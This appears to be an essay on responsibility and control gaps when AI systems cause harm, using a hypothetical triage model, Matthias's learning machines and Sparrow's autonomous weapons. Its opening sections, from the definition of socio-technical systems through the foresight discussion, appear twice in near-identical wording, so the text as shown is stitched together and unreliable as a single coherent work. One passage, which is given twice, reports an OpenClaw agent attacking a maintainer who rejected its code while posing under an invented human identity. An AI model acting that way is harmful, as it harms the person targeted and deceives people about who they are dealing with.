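# Responsibility gaps in socio-technical systems: when no component can control system-level behaviour

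## Responsibility and control in systems of people and machines

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. Examples include a hospital, an airline, a power grid and a company that answers its customers through AI agents. Such a system can do serious harm even when each component (any single part that can act, whether a person, a firm or a program) did roughly its job. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked who, if anyone, deserves blame for such harm or should pay for it. Engineers and AI safety researchers also ask whether anyone could have changed what the system did.

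Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term "system accidents" for accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. AI tools that only advise people can contribute to such accidents. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that a program, the operators it advises and the organisation around them already form a socio-technical system. Their example is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where a model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and people in a control room decide how to respond to its warnings. Effects in such a system need not be proportional to their causes. For example, a minor sensor fault and an operator's slight doubt, each harmless alone, can together lead the operator to ignore a critical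 warning. Studying the components one at a time may therefore not reveal how the whole system behaves.

### A hospital triage system

Suppose an emergency department uses a machine-learning model to help sort its patients. A software vendor trained the model on past records to give each new arrival a risk score from 0 to 100. The model performs as well as the vendor promised in the contract, but it still gives low scores to a small share of very sick people. A second firm, the integrator, connected the model to the hospital's systems and set the alarm to sound at 70. This threshold is within the vendor's recommended range, and on most nights a lower one would produce more alarms than the nurses could answer. A manager staffs the night shift for the number of alarms this threshold usually produces. The nurse on duty works down the list in the order shown on the screen, as the department's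 procedure requires.

One night a woman comes in with a serious infection but few of its usual signs. Her score of 64 triggers no alarm and leaves her near the bottom of the list, and nobody on the shift has time to recheck low-scoring patients. When the nurse reaches her five hours later, she is critically ill. She survives with permanent kidney damage. The vendor, the integrator, the manager and the nurse had each done their assigned part.

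### Five senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the woman's injury can have several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain that uses the word in several senses. *Hart on Responsibility* lists Hart's four senses: role, cause, liability and capacity, where capacity means the mental abilities a person needs to be answerable for anything. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, counts six. Everyone involved in the hospital case is a competent adult, so five distinctions are enough here.

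Someone may be responsible in the sense of having caused the harm. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The score of 64, the threshold of 70, the thin staffing and the nurse's adherence to the list together ensured the long wait, and a change in any one of them that night would probably have brought someone to the woman in time. All four parties therefore count as causes. So does the model, since the test applies to things as well as people. The test does not rank the causes, and meeting it does not imply blame. The National Health Service in England has advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overdone,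 since causing a harm is only one of the things that blame requires.

A duty to prevent the harm, by contrast, looks forward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility and notes that people often divide it up. For example, the doctor has to prescribe the right drug, and the patient has to take it correctly. Whether someone has fulfilled a duty can depend on how the organisation words it. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes that many of our responsibilities are for results, so a ship's captain has to get the passengers safely to port and not just try to. The nurse fulfilled her duty if it was to work down the list, but not if it was to see that dangerously ill people got care in time, in which case perhaps the manager failed too. However, a hospital cannot fairly create a duty to secure that result simply by writing it into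 a contract. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suit its context, not clash with the person's other duties and be achievable with the support available, and one nurse on a night shift could hardly catch every patient whose risk the model underestimates.

In most philosophical writing, being responsible means deserving blame. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini 2013) gives the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The host comes back from the kitchen and angrily asks who is responsible. The host wants to know who knocked it over and also whether anyone was at fault, which would justify resentment or a demand for an apology. In the hospital, the woman's family may ask the same question just as angrily, and the list of causes will not answer it.

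A fourth sense is having to give an account. The standard definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. Bovens includes consequences because their possibility, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. A vendor that publishes its model's error rates is transparent, and it becomes accountable when, for example, a hospital inquiry can question it about those rates and recommend ending the contract.

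People can owe an account without deserving blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the case of a driver who runs into a parked car because well-maintained steering suddenly fails. The car's owner may rightly expect an explanation, and the explanation then clears the driver. All four parties in the hospital could stand in that position. (Moral philosophers, Porter and colleagues among them, also use "accountability" for deserving blame, which makes the literature harder to read than it need be.)

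Accountability requires someone who can answer for what happened. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) used published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify twenty conditions under which no such person is available. They found seventeen of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so a forum would have had only the program to question.

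Legal liability, the duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it, has its own rules. As Porter and colleagues summarise it, a negligence claim in common-law countries such as England and the United States requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. If all four parties acted as reasonable people in their positions would, there was no breach and the woman's negligence claim fails. Under vicarious liability, however, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, so the hospital would have had to pay for a nurse's carelessness even if its management had done everything well. The model itself cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

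### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually make blame depend on two conditions. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise, or at least guided what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act might lead to. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes these conditions as each necessary and together sufficient.

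*Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses another broken vase to show each condition failing in turn. In the first version, a child rushes past a visitor in a hallway and knocks him into a Ming vase. He breaks it, but he has no control over his stumble. In the second, he opens a door in the ordinary way and smashes a vase that someone has just put behind it. He controls his movement but could not have known that it would break the vase. He is not to blame in either version.

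Ignorance is not always an excuse. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button in a gym, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. If he had ignored a conspicuous sign above the button explaining its function, most philosophers would consider him culpable for not knowing. Some then argue that he is culpable for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he ignored the sign, or if his failure to know that resulted from an earlier lapse that he knew was wrong. Because the same condition applies to each earlier lapse, this regress would leave very few people to blame for anything. Opponents reply that blame does not require conscious awareness, since a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the danger never came to mind.

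The vendor and the integrator raise a different difficulty, about how specific their foresight has to be. On one view a person must have foreseen the kind of event that occurred, while on another they need only have foreseen that someone might come to harm. Neither firm foresaw this woman or her infection, but both knew almost for certain that a model with a published error rate would eventually underrate a patient who needed help. I find it hard to see how they could plead ignorance on the broader view.

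## Responsibility and control in systems of people and machines

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. Examples include hospitals, airlines, power grids and companies that answer their customers through AI agents. Such a system can do serious harm even when each component (any person, firm, program or other single part that can act) did roughly its job. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked who, if anyone, deserves blame for such harm or ought to pay for it. Engineers and AI safety researchers ask instead whether anyone could have changed what the system did.

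Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term "system accidents" for accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. AI tools that only advise people can contribute to such accidents. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that a program, the operators it advises and the organisation around them already form a socio-technical system. Their example is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. A model there predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, and people in a control room decide how to respond to the warning. Effects in such a system need not be proportional to their causes. For example, a minor sensor fault and an operator's slight doubt can together leave a critical warning unheeded. Studying the components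 one at a time may therefore not reveal the system-level behaviour.

### A hospital triage system

Suppose an emergency department uses a machine-learning model to help sort its patients. A software vendor trained the model on past records to give each arrival a risk score from 0 to 100. The model performs as well as the contract promised, but it still gives low scores to a small share of very sick people. A second firm, the integrator, connected the model to the hospital's systems and set an alarm to sound for scores of 70 or above. That threshold is within the vendor's recommended range, and on most nights a lower one would produce more alarms than the nurses could answer. A manager staffs the night shift for the usual number of alarms at that threshold. The nurse on duty works through the list in the order shown on the screen, as the department's procedure requires.

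One night a woman comes in with a serious infection but few of its usual signs. Her score is 64, so no alarm sounds and she stays near the bottom of the list. Nobody on the shift has time to recheck low-scoring patients. By the time the nurse reaches her five hours later, she is critically ill. She survives with permanent kidney damage. The vendor, the integrator, the manager and the nurse have each done their assigned part.

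### Five senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the woman's injury can have several answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain that uses the word in several senses. *Hart on Responsibility* lists four senses from his discussion, which are role, cause, liability and capacity. Capacity means the mental abilities a person needs to be answerable for anything. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* lists six senses. The hospital case needs only five, because everyone involved is a competent adult and capacity is not in question.

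Someone may be responsible in the sense of having caused the harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The score of 64, the threshold of 70, the thin staffing and the nurse's adherence to the list together ensured the long wait, and changing any one of them that night would probably have brought someone to the woman in time. All four parties therefore count as causes, and so does the model, since the test applies to things as well as people. The test does not rank the causes, and meeting it does not imply blame. The National Health Service in England has advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is easy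 to overstate, since blame requires more than having caused the harm.

A duty to prevent the harm, by contrast, looks forward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility and notes that people often divide it. For example, the doctor has to prescribe the right drug, and the patient has to take it correctly. Whether someone has fulfilled a duty can depend on how the organisation words it. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes that many of our responsibilities are for results, so a ship's captain has to get the passengers safely to port, not just try to. The nurse fulfilled her duty if it was to work down the list, but not if it was to see that dangerously ill people got care in time, and perhaps the manager failed in that duty too. But a hospital cannot fairly create the more demanding duty just by writing it into a contract. Porter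 and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the person's other duties. One nurse on a night shift could hardly catch every patient whom the model underrates.

Most philosophical writing uses "responsibility" in the sense of deserving blame. In an example from *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013), a party guest knocks over an expensive vase, and the host angrily asks who is responsible. The host wants to know whether anyone was at fault, so that resentment or a demand for compensation would be appropriate. The woman's family may ask the hospital the same question, and a list of causes will not answer it.

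A person may also be responsible in the sense of having to give an account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if none follow, distinguishes accountability from only providing information. A vendor that publishes its model's error rates is transparent, but it becomes accountable when, for example, a hospital inquiry can question it about those rates and recommend ending the contract.

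People can owe an explanation without deserving blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the case of a driver who runs into a parked car because well-maintained steering suddenly fails. The car's owner may rightly expect to hear how it happened, and the explanation then clears the driver. All four parties in the hospital could stand in that position. (Moral philosophers, Porter and colleagues among them, also use "accountability" for deserving blame, which makes the literature harder to read than it need be.)

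Accountability requires a person who can answer for what a system does. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) used published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify twenty conditions that can leave an AI system without such a person. They found seventeen of these in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so an accountability forum would have had only the program to question.

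Legal liability, the duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it, has its own rules. As Porter and colleagues summarise it, a negligence claim in common-law countries such as England and the United States requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. If all four parties acted as reasonable people in their positions would, there was no breach, and the woman's negligence claim fails. Under vicarious liability, however, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, so the hospital would have had to pay for a nurse's carelessness even if its management had done everything well. The model itself cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

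### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually think blame depends on two conditions. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise, or at least guided what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act might lead to.

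*Legal and Moral Responsibility* describes two cases in which a visitor breaks a vase but is not to blame, first because he lacks control and then because he lacks knowledge. In the first case, a child rushes past him in a hallway and knocks him into a Ming vase. He had no control over his stumble. In the second, he opens a door in the ordinary way and smashes a vase that someone has just put behind it. He controlled the movement but could not have known what it would do.

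Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a wall button in a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. If a conspicuous sign above the button explained what it did, most philosophers would not accept John's ignorance as an excuse. Some argue that he is culpable for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he ignored the sign, or if ignoring it resulted from an earlier lapse that he knew was wrong. This regress threatens to leave very few people to blame for anything. Opponents reply that blame does not require conscious awareness of wrongdoing. For example, a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the danger never came to mind.

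For the vendor and the integrator, the difficulty is instead how specific their foresight must be. On one view, a person must have foreseen the kind of event that occurred; on another, it is enough to have foreseen that someone might be harmed. Neither firm knew about this woman or her infection, but both knew with near certainty that a model with a known error rate would eventually underrate a patient who needed help. On the broader view, they can hardly plead ignorance. Their better defence is that they did nothing wrong, since every threshold misses some patients and a lower one would have set off more alarms than the nurses could handle.

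Attributionists, whose position the same encyclopedia sets out in *Moral Responsibility*, dispute these conditions. They hold that people can deserve blame even for things outside their control, provided that these reflect their judgements and values. Most of the debate about machines nevertheless takes both conditions for granted. In that debate, a responsibility gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility anyone can properly bear and how much, intuitively, someone should bear, as Da Silva (2024) describes it in *Responsibility Gaps*.

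### Two meanings of control

"Control" is as difficult a term as "responsible". In moral philosophy, it refers to a person's control over their own conduct. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind that matters for blame. A person has guidance control over an action when the action comes from that person's own way of deciding, and that way of deciding is suitably responsive to reasons, including moral ones. Guidance control does not require the power to bring about anything different. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) gives the example of a driver who deliberately turns right and so guides the car, even if a hidden fault would have sent it right whatever the driver tried.

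In engineering, control means the ability to steer a system. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) applies this idea to AI, treating governance as a control problem over a "socio-technical plant", where "plant" means whatever a controller acts on. The plant's condition includes how the software behaves, the setting it runs in and what people do with it, and society's values limit how the plant may change over time. To keep the system within those limits, a controller must know its present condition, be able to change it and have some idea of what a change will do.

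Either kind of control can exist without the other. The nurse had guidance control over her decision to follow the list, because she understood the procedure and would presumably have departed from it for a patient who collapsed in front of her. She could not steer the triage system, because she controlled neither the threshold nor the staffing. A program that tracked waiting times and lowered the threshold whenever nurses were free would steer the system within narrow limits, but nobody could sensibly resent it. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently.

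So "no one is to blame" does not follow from "no one could control the system" without an extra premise. If the manager had cut the night shift to save money, knowing that patients would go unwatched, she could deserve blame for that decision even though she could not control the model or the alarm. Her guidance control over the cut would satisfy the control condition on responsibility for it.

### Who answers, and who could have changed the outcome

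When a socio-technical system causes harm, one question is who answers for it, whether by taking blame, explaining what happened or paying compensation. Another is whether anyone could have redirected the system before the harm occurred.

A factory owner can be legally responsible for pollution without having been able to prevent it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* discusses the offence, in English law at the time, of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water. A person could commit it without knowing, or having any reason to know, that it was happening. Suppose the owner takes every reasonable precaution, but a tank leaks into a river through a flaw that no inspection would have found. A court can still convict the owner. The paper calls such convictions unjust because they condemn someone who had no fair opportunity to avoid the offence. It also gives the practical argument for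 them, which is that knowledge is hard to prove and a law that requires proof of it deters fewer people. Whether or not the conviction is justified, it does not show that the owner could have stopped the leak.

In the opposite case, someone has the power to stop a system but no duty to use it. Suppose that on the night the woman comes in, an electrician working beside the hospital's server room could cut the power to the triage software. The nurses would go back to sorting patients by hand, and one of them would examine her within minutes. The electrician could therefore have changed the outcome, but has no role in triage and no reason to think that anything is wrong, and owes nobody an explanation for leaving the switch alone. Even an electrician who had read that such models miss some patients would hardly be obliged to shut down an emergency department's software for that reason. Porter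 and colleagues say that we have a moral duty to come to the aid of others "in some circumstances", and seeing the woman collapse next to a call button would presumably be one of them. That duty would come from her evident need and the ease of pressing the button, so an electrician with no access to the server room would have it too.

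## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

With most machines, it is fairly clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. According to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, an operating manual describes what a machine does in normal use, which lets the operator predict and so control its behaviour. The operator is then responsible for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. People who burn down their houses with a candle are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

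Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn while they work. His argument has four premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if that person had enough control over what produced it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack that control over some of the things it does.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
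4. Some of the resulting harms nevertheless call for blame.

It follows that some harms warrant blame even though nobody deserves it. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, and he means both legal and moral responsibility.

### The elevator that learned

One of his examples is a set of elevators in an office tower. Their software uses reinforcement learning, so it tries different actions and adjusts its own settings based on the results. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle elevators should learn to wait there, then stop doing so when it ends. Because the software learns by trial and error, some bad decisions are part of the design. Suppose the elevators leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he suffers a large loss because he misses a meeting.

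The elevator's software has changed its settings since the manufacturer installed it, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but Matthias thinks this does not help, because a statistical fact does not rule out individual errors. The building's manager only switched the system on, and it makes no sense to blame an elevator. If someone ought to answer for the executive's loss, there is a responsibility gap.

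Matthias thinks programmers have lost control gradually. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may apply them in an order its programmer did not foresee, but people can still read the rules. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its numerical weights, so engineers have to test how it behaves. If the network also keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. The triage model in the hospital example falls between the expert system and the network that keeps learning. It stopped learning before the hospital installed it, so the vendor could measure how often it underrates sick patients but could not predict which ones.

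Another of his examples shows how heavily the argument depends on the premise that someone deserves blame. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and it falls into a hole too. Nobody had enough control in either case, yet he sees a problem only in the second. Matthias points out that learning machines are spreading and society will not give them up. That makes the question more pressing, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame for the lost vehicle or for the executive's missed meeting.

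### A war crime by a machine

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) argues against autonomous weapons using a case in which the demand for blame is much harder to dismiss. An aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system's calculations lead it to attack, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and there is no targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

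Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility, starting with the programmers. If they warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, those who deployed it anyway took on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by definition make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

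The commanding officer seems a better candidate. Officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow thinks the same holds for existing weapons that can go astray. But he argues that the more autonomously a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for those choices.

The remaining candidate is the machine, which Sparrow argues could be responsible only if people could punish it. Punishment requires suffering that matters morally, so people who punished a machine and then found that it was innocent would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. He doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, reaches the same conclusion about present machines but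 leaves open whether future ones could be responsible. If a scientist replaced a person's neurons one by one with microchips that did the same work, it would be rash to insist that the result could not feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them responsible for knocking over a vase.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not fully understand their moral significance. Their commanders do not control them, and the children are not responsible for what they do. Sparrow expects machines to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

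Sparrow's case against the weapons also rests on the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". He allows for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but combat may become too fast for human decisions, and a pilot who fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft as hostile already depends on the computer's classification. Sparrow therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic and that morality and law have to adapt.

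### What counts as a gap

Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between theory and strong intuition, so a gap exists only where people strongly feel that blame is due. A hurricane that destroys a house despite every precaution leaves no gap, because nobody thinks anyone is to blame. The definition also allows for partial gaps, in which several people each deserve a little blame for a disaster but the total still seems too small.

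It also matters whether no one is responsible or the responsible person is just hard to find. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand but has long gone. The unidentified operator of the OpenClaw agent is a similar case. Better records could identify the responsible person in such cases, but in those that interest Matthias and Sparrow, even complete records would not reveal anyone who deserves blame.

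The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich suggests a test for whether blame is due, and Da Silva considers it plausible. There is a responsibility gap if no one is responsible for what a machine or group with goals but no moral understanding does, but a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, objects that the answer depends on which human we imagine. A pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers out of spite would be responsible, but one acting under a delusion might not be.

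### Blaming those who deploy the machine

Himmelreich denies that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps. He and several other philosophers argue that, once a case is properly described, some person usually had enough control to be responsible. A commander decides whether and where to send the weapon, even without choosing its targets. On this view, Matthias and Sparrow are wrong to assume that blame requires control over the machine at the moment it does harm.

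The Cambridge chapter supports this with the case of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive, so she is responsible for the injury. The chapter argues that the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of someone who uses a self-driving car. Neither can predict the particular accident, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

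The chapter also uses the example of child soldiers, but to support the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. This seems right, but arming a child is wrong whatever happens next, so the example does not show who is responsible when deploying the machine was reasonable.

Königs argues that responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Suppose an engineer deploys an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to find out what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. Anyone who believes in gaps therefore has to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. He thinks nobody has yet done so.

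### A small risk, reasonably taken

Another of Matthias's examples is a good test of whether to blame whoever deploys the machine. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Suppose a clinic adopts it after careful trials, tells patients about the false alarms and sends everyone with a positive result to a city hospital for a second test. One farmer sells his herd to pay for treatment before the second test shows that he is healthy.

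The clinic meets all the conditions that the Cambridge chapter sets for responsibility. It chose to use the program, its choice contributed to the farmer's loss, and it knew such things could happen. The chapter says that those who take a risk are responsible for it and may face punishment if the harm occurs. But the clinic made the right decision, since without the program more people would die of undetected cancer, and it should make the same decision again. It may owe the farmer an explanation and perhaps some help with his losses, but it is hard to see what the clinic could be blamed for.

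Changing the details of the epileptic driver example shows the same thing. Suppose she has had no seizures for ten years and her doctor has cleared her to drive. If she then has one and injures a cyclist, she will probably feel terrible, but most people would call it an accident. The original example is persuasive because it leaves open how large the risk was, and readers may imagine that she was reckless. The chapter can still call the cleared driver responsible, because it uses the word only to mean that she is a candidate for blame or punishment, even if neither follows. In that sense there is no gap, but Matthias and Sparrow are asking who deserves blame.

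So the deployer can be blamed when the deployment was careless, but not when it was reasonable. This does not save Matthias's argument, because it is doubtful that anyone deserves blame in the reasonable cases. The clinic's innocence also has little to do with machine learning, since it would be just as innocent if it had used a chemical test with the same rate of false alarms. Matthias himself excuses the program's designers because they reduced the danger from errors and the program's limits were known, not because the program was unpredictable.

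The Cambridge chapter concedes that harms nobody could have foreseen may leave a gap. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer has a good excuse if it had to foresee the galloping, but not if it only had to foresee that a moving robot might hit a child. If general foresight is enough for responsibility, there will be few gaps, since almost any powerful machine might hurt someone. Those who require specific foresight will find many gaps, but they then have to explain why the harm is not just an accident.

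Gong (2025) proposes to close the gap by assigning responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily used their control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. In the lung cancer case, this rule would favour holding the program's seller responsible rather than a charitable clinic. That may be a fair way to share out costs, since those who profit from a risk can be expected to pay for it. It is less convincing as a rule for blame, because expecting a profit does not make a reasonable decision wrong.

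### Whether a gap would matter

If some gaps do exist, they might remove a reason to be careful, because manufacturers and commanders could cause harm without facing blame, claims for damages or punishment. Königs replies that this cannot happen if gaps arise only where people have taken proper care, since careless people would still face all three. His reply is sound in principle but less reassuring in practice, because the maker of a system that is hard to understand may easily claim that an accident was unforeseeable, and a victim may struggle to prove otherwise.

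He also rejects Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. The usual rules require armies to spare civilians, to keep unintended harm in proportion and to use the least harmful means available. Whether a weapon meets these requirements does not depend on whether anyone can take the blame. A government could show respect for the people its weapons killed by putting up a monument to them. The Cambridge chapter similarly suggests that a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth. But Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, which they would not learn from a monument or a funeral.

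Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction in terms, like a calamity that bothers nobody. The disagreement is partly verbal. Königs defines a gap as an absence of responsibility that results from a system's autonomy, whether or not anyone minds. He says that if the definition required blame to be appropriate, he would instead deny that gaps exist. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace such disputes to an older philosophical question about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. Someone who thinks resentment reveals who deserves what will take the anger of a victim's family as evidence of a gap, while others will see it as an understandable response to a terrible accident.

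Some responsibility gaps might be welcome. John Danaher, whose argument Da Silva summarises, considers tragic choices in which every option, including the right one, does serious harm. For example, if a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years. Danaher argues that it can be better to delegate such choices to a machine, which feels no anguish, even if no one is then responsible for the result. However, someone still has to decide how the machine will choose. If the rule favours younger patients, the people who approved it can be asked to defend it, so delegation may relieve the doctor without leaving a complete gap.

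### Several kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is a set of connected problems with different causes. Matthias mainly described a culpability gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap arises when people become less able to understand and explain what they and others have done. For example, the nurse may be unable to tell the woman's family why she was so low on the list, beyond pointing to the score.

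A public accountability gap arises when people cannot get reasons for a decision from the institutions that made it, as might happen if an inquiry asked the hospital why the model gave her a 64. The fourth, the active responsibility gap, is forward-looking. It arises when people overlook their duties because they do not properly understand how their work relates to what the technology does. The integrator's engineers might have regarded the alarm threshold as a technical setting and never asked what would happen to patients who scored just below it.

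These distinctions help to assess an objection from Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology creates a special gap. As Da Silva reports, Tigard argues that other practices, such as giving reasons for what happened, can address some apparent gaps in blame. An honest explanation might satisfy the woman's family if they wanted to understand what happened, but it would not if they wanted someone to admit wrongdoing. Da Silva therefore argues that software that explains its outputs could improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap.

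Danaher has also described a retribution gap, which Königs quotes him as defining as a "mismatch between the human desire for retribution" and the absence of suitable people to blame. He worries that people will lose trust in the legal system if robots cause harm and nobody is punished. This gap is harder to dismiss than Matthias's, because it depends only on what people want. It is also wider, since Danaher thinks that mere negligence does not justify retribution, so punishing careless engineers would not close it. Königs suggests that punishing them as a deterrent might still satisfy the public, and he does not think the law should cater to a desire for revenge in any case. That desire can cause trouble for courts and governments, but it does not show that anyone deserves to suffer.

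### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) propose giving up the idea of a responsibility gap altogether. They argue that harms caused by autonomous machines are either blameless or the fault of people involved earlier, such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, we should worry instead about machines that are more dangerous than they ought to be.

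Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue in *Artificial agents* (2024) that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it to someone. A responsibility gap would require blame to be both fitting and impossible to assign, which is a contradiction.

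This does not refute gaps in Da Silva's sense, because his definition refers to strong intuitions that someone should bear responsibility, and strong intuitions can be wrong. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why these intuitions might mislead. People tend to assume that a terrible outcome must be someone's fault, and they overlook people who are indirectly to blame. People also compare machines with competent adults, as Sparrow does with his human pilot. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and few people see a gap in blame when a toddler hurts someone.

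They propose the control gap in place of the responsibility gap. An agent has a control gap when its control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. "Moral control" is their more neutral term for what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, and how much of it an agent needs depends on the risk it poses to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober driver who drives carefully but has an accident because the sun is in her eyes does not have one. The same reasoning applies to the rural clinic, where catching cancers justified the false alarms.

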